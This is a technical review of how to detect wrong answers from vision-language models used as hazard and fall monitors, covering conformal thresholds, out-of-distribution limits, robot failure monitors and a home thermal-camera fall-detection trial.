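Repeated sampling reveals an error only if the answers vary. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability q each time, n independent samples all agree on it with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.99, fifteen samples are unanimous 86% of the time. The semantic entropy is then zero, just as it would be if all fifteen samples gave the correct answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested text-only models. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from ordinary errors well (AUROC 0.88) but did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors (0.46). Answer probability and P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors than on ordinary ones. Larger models made fewer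 ordinary errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

Reasoning at length before answering may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, again on text. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. In that model, a higher answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. A probability threshold set in one mode could therefore favour wrong answers in the other.

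A different model is more likely to disagree with a wrong answer than the same model asked again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. It is unclear whether this carries over to pictures. Two VLMs that have learned to call a person on the floor "lying" would agree with each other, and both of the main VLMs in OmniFall gave that label to nearly all the fallen people in UP-Fall.

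### Leaving a case to a person

Selective prediction means answering only when a score is high enough and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. Raising the required score lowers coverage, and also lowers the risk if answers with higher scores are less likely to be wrong.

When a person is available to review the footage, the system has a third option besides staying silent or sending someone. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 1,000, a needless visit a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.1, and the reviewer always judges correctly. Staying silent has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a hazard, p, is below 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. Sending someone at once has the lowest expected loss when 1 − p, the expected loss from a needless visit, is below 0.1, so p must exceed 0.9. Cases between 0.0001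 and 0.9 should go to the reviewer. When reviews carry such a small loss, the system should therefore act at a lower probability, and reviews replace most automatic alarms.

An operator who distrusts the probabilities can instead choose the threshold that gave the lowest loss on past cases. This becomes unreliable when a wrong automatic action counts as far worse than a review, because there are few past errors to set the threshold from. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this on a Portuguese language dataset, counting each wrong automatic action as equal to 100 reviews. For one model, the fitted threshold gave a loss of 0.90 per case on new data, compared with 0.59 for the threshold calculated directly from the 100-to-1 ratio.

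*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) limits both kinds of error by leaving more cases undecided. The number left undecided depends on how well the scores separate the classes. In the three invented excavator scenes from the section on controlled experiments, the safe images scored −0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 and the dangerous ones 0.4, 1.3 and 2.1. Avoiding every error means answering SAFE only below 0.4 and HAZARD only above 1.5, which leaves four of the six images undecided. If 1% of the clips from the twenty cameras were undecided, the reviewer would get 288 a day, as many as the false alarms at 99% specificity.

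### A threshold with a proven error rate

Split conformal prediction gives a bound on the error rate without requiring calibrated probabilities. For an error rate of 10%, it works as follows.

1. Collect 99 labelled clips that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each clip a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, so that high scores mark bad mistakes.
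3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new clip, score each possible answer in the same way and keep every answer at or below the threshold.

The proof is a counting argument. Adding the score for the new clip's correct answer to the other 99 gives 100 scores. If the new clip resembles the old ones, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. For 90 of those ranks, it is no higher than the threshold, so the method keeps the correct answer at least 90% of the time. In general, with n clips and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

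Suppose the threshold is 0.70. If a new clip has probabilities of 0.78 for HAZARD and 0.22 for SAFE, the score is 0.22 for HAZARD and 0.78 for SAFE, so only HAZARD remains. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, both answers remain and the clip goes to a person. A model with poor probabilities leaves more clips undecided, but the 90% guarantee still holds.

The guarantee applies to all clips together, so it is nearly worthless for rare hazards. If one clip in 1,000 shows a hazard, a system can keep the correct answer for more than 90% of clips and still discard HAZARD on every clip that shows one. Calibrating on hazards alone fixes this.

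*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) sets alarm thresholds for conventional detectors rather than VLMs. The method sorts the alarm scores of n images with fire or smoke and places the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The system raises an alarm for any new image that scores at or above the threshold. By a counting argument, a new image with fire or smoke scores below the threshold with a probability of at most α.

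### How many hazards the proof needs

If α(n + 1) is less than 1, k is zero and the guarantee holds only if the system raises an alarm for every image. A useful threshold therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 examples of the hazard. The last column below uses the rate of about one confirmed fall every 7,300 hours from the hospital study by Gabriel and colleagues.

| Permitted share of misses | Fewest examples | Hours of monitoring to record that many falls |
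| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 66,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 139,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 723,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 7.3 million |

A single camera would take more than 800 years to record 999 falls at that rate.

The minimum of 19 falls also gives a weak guarantee, because the bound holds only on average over all the sets of examples an operator might have collected. With 19 falls, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, which is too high if those falls happen to be easy to recognise. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁹, or 38% for a miss rate above 5% and 14% for one above 10%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of missing no more than 5% of falls needs at least 59 examples.

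None of this limits false alarms. Sandireddy's two detectors separated images with fire or smoke from the others very well, with AUROCs of 0.99 or more. When the target miss rate was 5%, they raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images, depending on the detector and on how Sandireddy combined its outputs into one score. When the target was 1%, they raised false alarms on 6.7% to 21.9%. Some fires scored zero because the detector found nothing in the image, so no threshold above zero could include them.

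The bound also averages over the kinds of hazard in the calibration set. At the 5% target, the detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, but the easier images with flames brought the overall miss rate down. A fall detector could likewise meet its overall target while missing most people who slide slowly from a chair. A separate 5% bound for these falls would require at least 19 calibration examples of them.

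One way around the shortage is to calibrate on the plentiful class. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, monitor robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and set the alarm threshold from successful runs alone. The guarantee then limits false alarms on new successful runs, but does not cover how many failures the monitor catches. A camera operator has plenty of harmless footage too. Limiting false alarms to one clip in 28,800 would take at least 28,799 harmless clips that are not near-copies of one another.

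### When new cases differ from the old ones

All these proofs assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. An operator could collect 999 falls quickly by hiring actors, but an older woman's fall is not exchangeable with theirs. If falls like hers tend to score lower than staged ones, the system misses more than the permitted share, and the operator cannot detect this from the calibration data. An OOD hazard breaks the assumption by definition, so the guarantee does not hold for the events where an operator most needs it.

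Statisticians have extended the method in ways that recover part of the guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration example a weight equal to how much more common its kind is in use than in the calibration set:

w(x) = p(x in use) / p(x in calibration)

If slow slides from a chair make up 10% of the calibration falls but 40% of the falls in a care home, each slow slide gets a weight of 4 and each other fall a weight of about 0.67. The guarantee then holds again if the weights are right and the same kind of scene means the same thing in the calibration set and the care home. Weighting can't correct for slow slides if the calibration set contains none.

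Adaptive versions adjust the permitted error rate after each real hazard:

next α = current α + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the system missed the hazard and 0 if it caught it, and γ is the size of the adjustment. Each miss makes the system more likely to raise an alarm. The long-run miss rate approaches the target however the hazards change, but only slowly. With a target and starting value of 5% and γ = 0.05, the proof guarantees that the average miss rate over T hazards is within 20/T of the target. After 100 falls that still allows a miss rate of 25%, and at one fall a month, 100 falls take more than eight years. The system also has to learn about every fall it missed, and a fall may go unreported if the person gets up without help.

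Shift-robust versions assume a limit on how different the new cases can be. If the probability of any kind of outcome differs by at most ε between calibration and use, the miss rate can exceed the permitted rate by at most ε. An operator who wants a miss rate of at most 5% and allows for a shift of 3 percentage points can calibrate at 2%, which raises the minimum number of calibration examples from 19 to 49. If the shift could be 5 points or more, the operator can guarantee the 5% limit only by raising an alarm for every clip. The operator has to choose ε in advance, and past data alone can't show how unfamiliar future hazards will be.

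### What no detector can promise

Detectors for unfamiliar cases, which are meant to catch hazards unlike anything in the calibration set, also have proven limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when an algorithm that learns only from familiar data can approach the best possible detector, given more and more of that data. They show that no algorithm can do so for every possible mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data when the two may overlap. In some settings it remains impossible even without overlap, because the algorithm can't tell from its training data where the unfamiliar cases will lie.

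The unattended suitcase is an example of such overlap, because its picture doesn't show whether the owner is coming back. The operator can still use the cost rule. If one such bag in 500 is abandoned, a calibrated model should give each bag a 0.002 probability of being abandoned. That is high enough to send someone when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a check.

Fang and colleagues also prove that OOD detection is learnable under certain conditions, such as when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, partly because it requires a single number of examples that suffices for every case. If that number can vary from case to case,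 several of the negative results become positive. This is encouraging for research, but it is less helpful to an operator who doesn't know which case applies and so can't tell when there are enough examples.

An operator can count how often a detector of unfamiliar cases raises false alarms on ordinary footage, but no representative collection of unknown hazards exists on which to count its misses. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) therefore separates general detectors of unfamiliar cases from checks for specific, known problems. In its example, a driving component is approved only for Germany, half of the out-of-scope cases arise because the car has left the country, and a location check detects 99% of those. The check therefore catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. An operator could make the same calculation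 for a tipped-over camera or a covered lens, but not for a kind of fall that nobody has filmed.

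## Experiments on catching wrong answers before a system acts

The doubt scores described in the previous section can protect a system only if they differ between right and wrong answers. Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two.

Even with a respectable AUROC, people can still have many cases to review. Suppose a VLM is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator wants to catch 18 of the 20 errors by referring doubtful cases to a person. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the numbers are as follows.

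| AUROC for spotting errors | Cases referred, of 100 | Accuracy on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 84 | 88% |
| 0.78 | 64 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 97% |

A score with an AUROC of 0.60 is nearly worthless here, since referring 90 cases at random would catch as many errors on average.

Measured values cover this whole range. The classifier that Mann and colleagues trained on LLaVA's internal vectors reached 0.956, while the token probabilities of robot models, described below, mostly stay under 0.62. There is little evidence on hazards. Farooq and colleagues found that InternVL tended to be more confident when it was wrong about a robot's surroundings. Published figures are hard to find both for VLMs' calibration error on hazard images and for how many cases a hazard monitor must refer in order to reach a given accuracy.

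### Sending doubtful hazard pictures to a person

*General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that used a model's uncertainty to decide which examples people should label. The researchers collected 3,006 photographs of traffic, building sites and warehouses and paired each with five sets of safety rules. For each pair, a VLM (LLaVA) judged whether the scene complied with the rules, violated them or was unrelated to them. It answered twice, first to a plain prompt and then to a longer one that told it to think before answering and state its confidence. If the answers differed or the stated confidence was low, a person supplied the label. Otherwise the researchers used the model's answer as a training label.

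This saved more than 65% of the labelling work, and the resulting model did about as well as one trained entirely on human labels. That is useful for training, but a live alarm also needs wrong answers to be caught, which the 65% does not measure. Before training, LLaVA was right on 67% of the pairs with the longer prompt, and always answering "not applicable" would have scored about 60%. If a third of the answers are wrong and people check about a third of the pairs, nearly every pair they check has to be one the model got wrong to leave few errors among the rest.

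Disagreement between the two prompts' answers is also an imperfect sign that the model is unsure. The plain prompt was right on only 45% of the pairs, and the difference in accuracy between the prompts alone means that their answers must differ on at least 22% of them. The check would also miss an error that the model makes under both prompts, such as calling a fallen woman "lying".

### New subjects and new cameras

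An unfamiliar picture is another reason to doubt a model's answer. Ju and colleagues, whose eye-scan results appear in the previous section, also compared new subjects with changed imaging on chest images and tissue slides. Their models are related to CLIP and don't write answers. The list of categories for eye scans contained healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy. The new subjects were two other eye diseases, and the changed imaging was scans from a wider-angle device. For the chest, the new subject was COVID-19 pneumonia and the changed imaging was CT instead of X-ray. Everyday photographs were meant to be the easy case.

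The simplest method applied the MCM score to plain label names. Ju and colleagues also tried replacing the names with several levels of clinical description. The table gives AUROC for detecting each kind of unfamiliar picture.

| Scans and method | New disease | Changed imaging | Everyday photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye, label names | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Eye, descriptions | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
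| Eye, descriptions and fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Chest, label names | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Chest, descriptions | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

The descriptions more than doubled the eye model's AUROC for the new scanner. But they made the chest model worse than guessing at detecting non-medical photographs, because some of the models gave nearly all of these the same label with high confidence. Fine-tuning the eye model on a few labelled scans helped with new diseases but lost much of the gain on the new scanner. A third model, for tissue slides, had an AUROC of 0.40 or lower for changed imaging, with or without the descriptions.

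A detector that does well with new cameras may fail on new kinds of event, or vice versa, so an operator would need separate test footage for each.

### A second program on a building site

A second program that processes the same picture differently might catch errors that the VLM's own scores don't reveal. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (Adil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests this with VLMs of up to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on site. A fast object detector first finds the workers and ten kinds of heavy machinery. Software then lists each one with a name and position, such as a worker "w1" slightly right of centre. The VLM receives the photograph, the list and definitions of four kinds of hazard: missing protective equipment, falls, being struck or crushed, and unsafe surroundings.

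On 1,833 photographs, the list raised Gemma 3 4B's F1 from 34.5 to 50.6, and all six models improved. The kind of error also changed, which F1 does not show. The next table gives the results for two models per 100 real hazards, calculated from the published precision, recall and F1.

| Model and input | Hazards found | Hazards missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, photograph only | 57 | 43 | 176 |
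| Gemma 3 4B, photograph and list | 44 | 56 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, photograph only | 60 | 40 | 162 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, photograph and list | 38 | 62 | 27 |

The list removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms, but both models missed more hazards with it. It is an improvement only if a missed hazard is less than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm for Gemma, or about 6 times as bad for Qwen. A site manager would probably consider missing a worker about to be crushed much worse than that, and would then be better off without the list, as long as staff could cope with the false alarms.

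Hits and false alarms both fell, so some of the gain may come from what Zhou calls a lower offset rather than from better recognition. Adil and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the list, which steers the models towards dangers around the listed workers and machines. The list never includes unguarded edges or bare wires. The detector also missed about one worker in eight in its own test.

The reference answers may also have gaps. GPT-4o drafted the hazard labels and a trained annotator corrected them, so if both missed a hazard, a VLM's correct report of it counts as a false alarm.

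### Similar scenes and a checklist

*Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on invented hazards, such as a fall risk reported on a scaffold with proper guardrails. Its system searches 1,040 annotated site photographs for scenes that resemble the new one, then checks the suspected hazard against a list of visible conditions, all of which must hold. It looks up the safety regulations only after this confirmation, so an invented hazard is less likely to lead to a formal violation report.

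On 260 other photographs, the full system had a precision of 0.939 and a recall of 0.896. The published "hallucination rate" of 6.1% is one minus the precision, so it isn't separate evidence. This rate was much lower than for the VLM alone, and most of the improvement came from the retrieved photographs.

At the confirmation step, retrieval alone had an F1 of 0.923. Adding the checklist raised F1 to 0.941 and precision to 0.987, which implies a recall of about 0.90. Orooje and colleagues report 89.8% coverage for the retrieval step. If coverage means the share of cases where the search found a usable match, the missed hazards may largely be those with no similar picture in the collection. The method would then be weakest on rare hazards.

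A checklist whose conditions must all hold can also cause additional misses. If a VLM recognises each of three true conditions 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it confirms all three for only 86% of real hazards.

### When both checks miss the same person

How much a second check helps depends on whether it fails on the same pictures as the first. Suppose a VLM and a detector each miss 10% of fallen people. The table shows the share the whole system misses.

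| Overlap in their misses | Either can raise the alarm | Both must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond chance | 1% | 19% |
| Detector misses 60% of the people the VLM misses | 6% | 14% |
| Complete | 10% | 10% |

If the two checks miss exactly the same people, the second finds nobody that the first missed. Requiring both checks to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, but it never reduces misses, however much the misses overlap.

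The published construction scores don't show how often the detector and the VLM fail together. Some overlap is likely because both use the same camera. Neither can find a person hidden behind a sofa, and darkness or a dirty lens weakens both. Training can also cause overlap, as with the two OmniFall models that both tended to answer "lying". Passing the output of one check to the other may add to the shared errors. If the detector misses a worker, the list it passes on omits that worker, and the VLM may rely on the list instead of the image.

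An operator can run both checks on the same labelled falls and count how many both miss. A second program analysing the same video is more likely to fail for the same reasons as the first than a microphone or a pressure mat is.

### Monitors that read a robot's internal state

Researchers have tested runtime monitors more thoroughly in robotics, partly because they can record each attempt at a task as a success or failure. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control the robots in these tests. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80% to 90% for VLAs on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones.

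SAFE is a small network that computes a failure score at each step from the activations in the VLA's last layer. It learns from whole attempts labelled as successes or failures. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. The threshold is conformal and, like the one Park and colleagues use, limits only false alarms. Even that limit isn't guaranteed on new tasks, because the researchers set the threshold on familiar ones.

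On simulated tasks that SAFE was not trained on, its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78, while scores based on the VLA's token probabilities averaged only 0.54 to 0.62. Park and colleagues also found that token scores performed close to chance with OpenVLA, one of the same models. On new tasks, the mean of sensitivity and specificity was between 0.49 and 0.53.

SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. Drawing ten sample actions and measuring how much they vary made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times. But this method was slightly more accurate than SAFE in one of the four simulated set-ups, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.73.

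SAFE's training labels are crude because they mark every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the moments before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues instead train their detector to score the most suspicious moment of a failed attempt higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. They report that this beat the strongest earlier classifier by up to 11.7% in balanced accuracy.

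### Erratic plans and stalled progress

A robot can fail by behaving erratically or by steadily doing the wrong thing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with a separate check for each kind of failure. The first check, STAC, compares successive plans. Many robot models plan several movements ahead and plan again before finishing them, so successive plans overlap in time, and STAC treats a large difference between the overlapping parts as a warning. A robot that steadily carries a cup to the wrong shelf produces no such difference, so a VLM separately judges from the camera images whether the task is progressing.

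STAC did poorly on its own in later comparisons. Gu and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.85 on new tasks, depending on the VLA. They sampled only ten actions at each step, whereas the original method used 256. Their comparison also leaves out Sentinel's VLM, so it doesn't test the whole system.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures progress without a second model. Its probe is a linear formula that estimates the remaining share of the task from the VLA's internal state. The monitor compares this estimate with an average successful attempt. If such an attempt takes 40 seconds, half the task should remain after 20 seconds. If the probe gives 0.8 at that point, the robot is behind by 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold. The probe learns from successful attempts only, so nobody has to collect failed ones.

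The simulation experiments compared the probe with other monitors, including two that treat anything unlike a successful attempt as a failure. The AUROCs for telling failed attempts from successful ones were as follows.

| Monitor | Trained on all the tasks | Tested on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar camera images | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar internal state | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
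| Progress probe | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two unfamiliarity scores did well except on new tasks, where successful attempts also scored as unfamiliar. This fits Guérin and colleagues' argument that detecting unusual inputs is not the same as detecting errors.

### How late the alarms come

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured when the monitors raised alarms in 600 simulated attempts, half of which failed. They compared the monitors at a false-alarm rate of 5% on successful attempts. Robometer, the VLM in this comparison, has 4 billion parameters and specialises in judging a robot's progress.

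| Monitor | Failures detected halfway through | Three-quarters through | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE (version with memory) | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Robometer | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Every monitor missed at least 23% of the failures, and none detected more than 37% by the halfway point. If a robot failed 10 of every 100 tasks, the probe would catch about six of those failures and raise four or five false alarms. Many of the correct alarms would come too late to prevent a spill or a collision.

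Robometer took about half a second per check, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for the probe. Park and colleagues report that their internal monitor was 13.1% more accurate than a VLM-based one and over 2,000 times faster. A general, external VLM may therefore not be the best monitor for another model, although fine-tuning closed most of the gap in accuracy.

Results on a real robot arm were less consistent. When the arm poured coffee beans, the probe had an AUROC of 0.26 after training that included this task and 0.84 after training that left it out. One would expect the reverse, but with only 20 attempts per task, chance may explain much of the difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the probe struggles with this task because a few spilled beans take up a tiny part of the picture.

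### From failed tasks to missed hazards

All these monitors check whether a robot is failing at its own task. A robot could deliver a cup of tea perfectly while driving past a woman on the floor, which the monitors are not designed to detect. A progress probe also needs a task that usually unfolds in the same way, and a hallway camera has no such task.

Missed hazards often leave less evidence of the error than failed robot tasks do. If a robot drops a pot, later images show the pot on the floor and the robot's internal state changes. If a VLM labels a fallen woman "resting", the next image looks much the same and adds little evidence that the label was wrong. Researchers can also collect hundreds of failed attempts by running the robot, but a missed fall is recorded only if someone discovers it.

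Reading a model's internal state is more likely to carry over. A progress probe on PaliGemma, the ordinary VLM that the robot model was built on, detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for a probe on the robot model itself. Training on robot movements therefore helps but isn't essential. A similar probe for hazards would need many right and wrong answers from the rooms where it will operate, because a probe may fail in new settings, as Zhou's did on unedited photographs. The probe also couldn't recover a detail that the vision encoder had lost.

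### Waiting for a slow model

A VLM's correct answer may still come too late. The small models in the construction study processed about 0.42 images a second, or one every 2.4 seconds. A robot accompanying someone at a normal walking speed of 1.2 metres a second covers 2.9 metres in that time.

A planner can allow for the delay by permitting only movements that leave a safe fallback possible while the VLM is working. The fallback might be braking before an obstacle or pulling in to the wall. If the robot has two metres of clear floor ahead and needs half a metre to brake, it can travel 1.5 metres in the 2.4 seconds before the answer is due, so it has to stay below about 0.6 metres a second. If the VLM reports a danger, or gives no answer by the deadline, the robot carries out the fallback.

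A fast internal monitor could decide when the robot needs to slow down in this way, so that it doesn't have to move slowly all the time. This arrangement deals with delay, but it doesn't protect against a VLM that promptly answers "safe" when the scene is dangerous.

### A robot that acts on one yes

Liu, Vu and Liu (2026), in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, built a robot that follows a resident, carries out spoken requests and uses a VLM to look for falls. The VLM answers yes or no for each camera image. A single yes overrides the robot's navigation, halts it and makes it alert staff. The robot then asks the person aloud how they are.

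In a simulated care home, the robot correctly carried out 84 of 90 spoken requests, compared with 44 for a keyword-based system. It also correctly alerted a nurse in nine of ten trials when someone said they felt dizzy. For falls, the paper describes what the robot does after a detection but reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The ten participants in the user study were aged 20 to 30, and the system has not yet been tested in a real care home.

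Alerting staff immediately is defensible under the cost rule in the previous section, but acting on a single answer gives no protection against repeated errors. If the robot checked one image every ten seconds for 12 hours, a VLM with 99% specificity would raise about 43 false alarms a day. If the VLM misses a woman who has fallen, it will probably miss her in the next image too.

### Five steps for a suspected fall

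A robot could use movement and speech before relying on the VLM. The following sequence is an untested sketch based on the results above.

1. Detect. A fast detector looks for anyone low to the ground, with a threshold loose enough to find nearly everybody. It doesn't judge whether they fell. A 60-second timer starts.
2. Doubt. The VLM receives definitions of "fallen" and "resting" along with the preceding minute of video, and may also answer "can't tell". The answer "fallen" triggers a call to staff at once. The answer "resting" closes the case only in places where people normally lie, such as a bed.
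3. Look again. The robot moves to one side, keeping its distance, and repeats the question with the new view. If the answers differ, it calls staff. If both are "resting", it continues, because the same model can make the same mistake from both sides.
4. Ask. The robot asks aloud whether the person needs help. A clear "no" stops the alarm for now. A request for help, an unclear reply or silence leads to a call.
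5. Call. A member of staff receives the pictures and any reply, and decides what to do. The call also goes out if the timer expires before the robot has finished the other steps.

Suppose a woman falls in her kitchen and the robot's VLM labels her "resting". The robot keeps checking because she is on a kitchen floor. It looks from the other side and gets the same wrong answer, then asks whether she needs help. She doesn't reply, so staff get a call within a minute, even though the VLM was wrong both times. If she had been stretching, she could have prevented the call with a one-word reply.

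Outside the permitted resting places, only a spoken reply can cancel the alarm. Every extra check that can dismiss a case adds another way to miss a fall. If the VLM's first answer, its second answer and the spoken reply could each cancel the alarm, and each wrongly did so for 5% of real falls, the system would miss about 14% of them, compared with 5% if only the reply could cancel it.

The reply can also be misleading, because embarrassment or confusion may lead some people on the floor to say they are fine. The robot should therefore return after a few minutes and call staff if the person is still down. People with hearing loss or dementia may give no useful reply, in which case the robot calls staff after a short delay.

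The robot that Liu, Vu and Liu built would need a rule change to take the second look, because its software blocks navigation commands during an emergency, although the paper also describes the robot fetching things for the person afterwards. The gimbal can turn the camera while the robot stands still, but this doesn't show what is behind a table.

### When stopping is not safe

Halting makes sense if someone is lying close to the robot's wheels, but it can do harm in other situations. A robot that stops in a doorway may keep staff from reaching the person who fell. One that stops following a dizzy resident may lose sight of her just before she falls, and one that stops while helping someone out of a chair could cause a fall.

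The fallback therefore has to depend on what the robot is doing. In the doorway, the robot should clear the way and then wait. While supporting someone, it should hold steady or lower them slowly. Gu and colleagues mention backing up and asking for help as alternatives to stopping, but their detector's score gives only the likelihood of failure, not which response is safe.

For a fixed camera, the equivalent of stopping is to withhold an uncertain answer. A carer who receives nothing will assume that all is well, so withholding an answer is safe only if it triggers a call. The call needs a working connection and someone on duty, and the system needs a second person to call if the first doesn't answer.

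## Trials in homes, stations and streets

How often a system raises false alarms in use depends on what happens on an ordinary day in a particular building, so a benchmark can't show it. Measuring it means running the system for days or months in a place where hardly anything goes wrong.

In October 2026, Junca and Junca reported how often a vision-language model that looks for falls in thermal video raised false alarms during continuous recording in an occupied home. They know of no earlier study that reported this for such a model.

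### A thermal camera in a bedroom

A thermal camera shows a warm body and its posture but no face, which makes it easier to accept in a home. The prototype combines a 160-by-120-pixel thermal camera with a microphone. When sound and movement cross a threshold, software cuts a clip that normally runs from 3 seconds before that moment to 15 seconds after. The software then converts the temperatures to colours and sends the clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model reports a fall, the device asks aloud whether the person is okay.

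Under the three-sentence prompt, the model must review the clip and its sound, and report a fall only if it is "very certain an upright person collapsed onto the floor". It must not treat a person who goes out of view, including behind furniture or below the frame, as having fallen.

Junca and Junca first tested the model on public recordings of six adults, aged 27 to 37, who staged 15 types of fall in a laboratory. The recordings are only 32 by 24 pixels and have no sound. The model detected 97 of 140 falls (69%) by the two people whose recordings were not used to develop the prompt, and 67% of the falls by all six. It flagged none of 499 harmless clips, 315 of which show someone lying on the floor or getting up.

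Those figures leave out the recordings of falls from a bed, in which the model missed all 24 falls and wrongly flagged 12 of the 64 harmless clips. Including these recordings lowers its sensitivity to 64% and its specificity to 98%. Junca and Junca also trimmed the harmless clips so that none contained a descent. The laboratory test therefore provides little evidence of whether the model can tell a fall from someone lying down on purpose.

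In 87 of the 135 missed falls (excluding the bed falls), the model described a controlled movement, such as crouching or kneeling. This may be partly because the falls were staged and the performers got up within seconds. The model recognised 77% of the falls in which the person was still on the floor at the end of the clip and 62% of those in which the person was already up. An older person who can't get up might therefore be easier to recognise, but the model did worst on slow falls from a crouch and falls from a chair, which may be closer to how frail people fall.

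### Zero alarms in 76 hours

The home test used eight days of recording from one lived-in bedroom with a desk. Junca and Junca removed the hours in which people staged falls or tested the device, which left 76 hours of ordinary life and 395 clips. The model classified none of the clips as a fall.

This does not mean that the false-alarm rate is zero. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ a day, the probability of having none in T days is

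P(no alarms) = exp(−λT)

A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of no false alarms would be 0.025. At that rate, the expected number of false alarms, λT, is 3.69. Since 76 hours is 3.17 days, the upper limit is 3.69/3.17, or about 1.2 false alarms a day. By the same method, it would take 26 days without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one a week, and 111 days to show that it is below one a month.

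The count of zero false alarms also depends on Junca and Junca's decision, made after they had the result, to exclude one afternoon. That afternoon, the model reported a fall when someone dropped behind the bed, stayed there for about ten seconds and came back on all fours. Junca and Junca remembered testing the device then, although no recorded reply confirmed it. With the afternoon included, there is one false alarm in 80 hours, and the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.7 a day. They disclose all this, and even the higher figure would be good for a fall detector.

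Sensitivity is much less certain. The model detected four of the nine staged falls in the camera's view, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of 14% to 79%. All nine took place on the same afternoon, because the camera's view covered most of the floor on only one of the eight days. Junca and Junca founded the company that develops the device, the company paid for the study, and members of their team staged the falls in a room they use themselves. Independent tests in other homes, with the camera mounted high enough to cover the floor, would be much stronger evidence.

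The model also flagged none of the 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor, including clips from a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. This was consistent with its instructions, which asked about a collapse. In practice, though, if the model missed a fall, it would not flag the person lying on the floor afterwards. Someone lying still might not trigger a clip at all, because the device needs movement to start one. Junca and Junca recommend asking separately whether anyone is on the floor now and for how long, which matches the distinction between "fall" and "fallen" in OmniFall.

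### One sentence in the prompt

The prompt's sentence about going out of view caused most of the misses at home. Junca and Junca had added it because, with an earlier prompt, the model reported falls that ended behind the bed, out of the camera's sight, and also reported most deliberate lie-downs. To measure the sentence's effect, they removed it and changed nothing else.

| Clips that Gemini 3.8 Flash called a fall | With the sentence | Without it |
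| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory falls, two held-out people | 69% | 83% |
| Home falls in view | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Home falls that ended out of view | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Deliberate lie-downs at home | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Clips of ordinary life at home | 0 of 395 | 0 of 73 |

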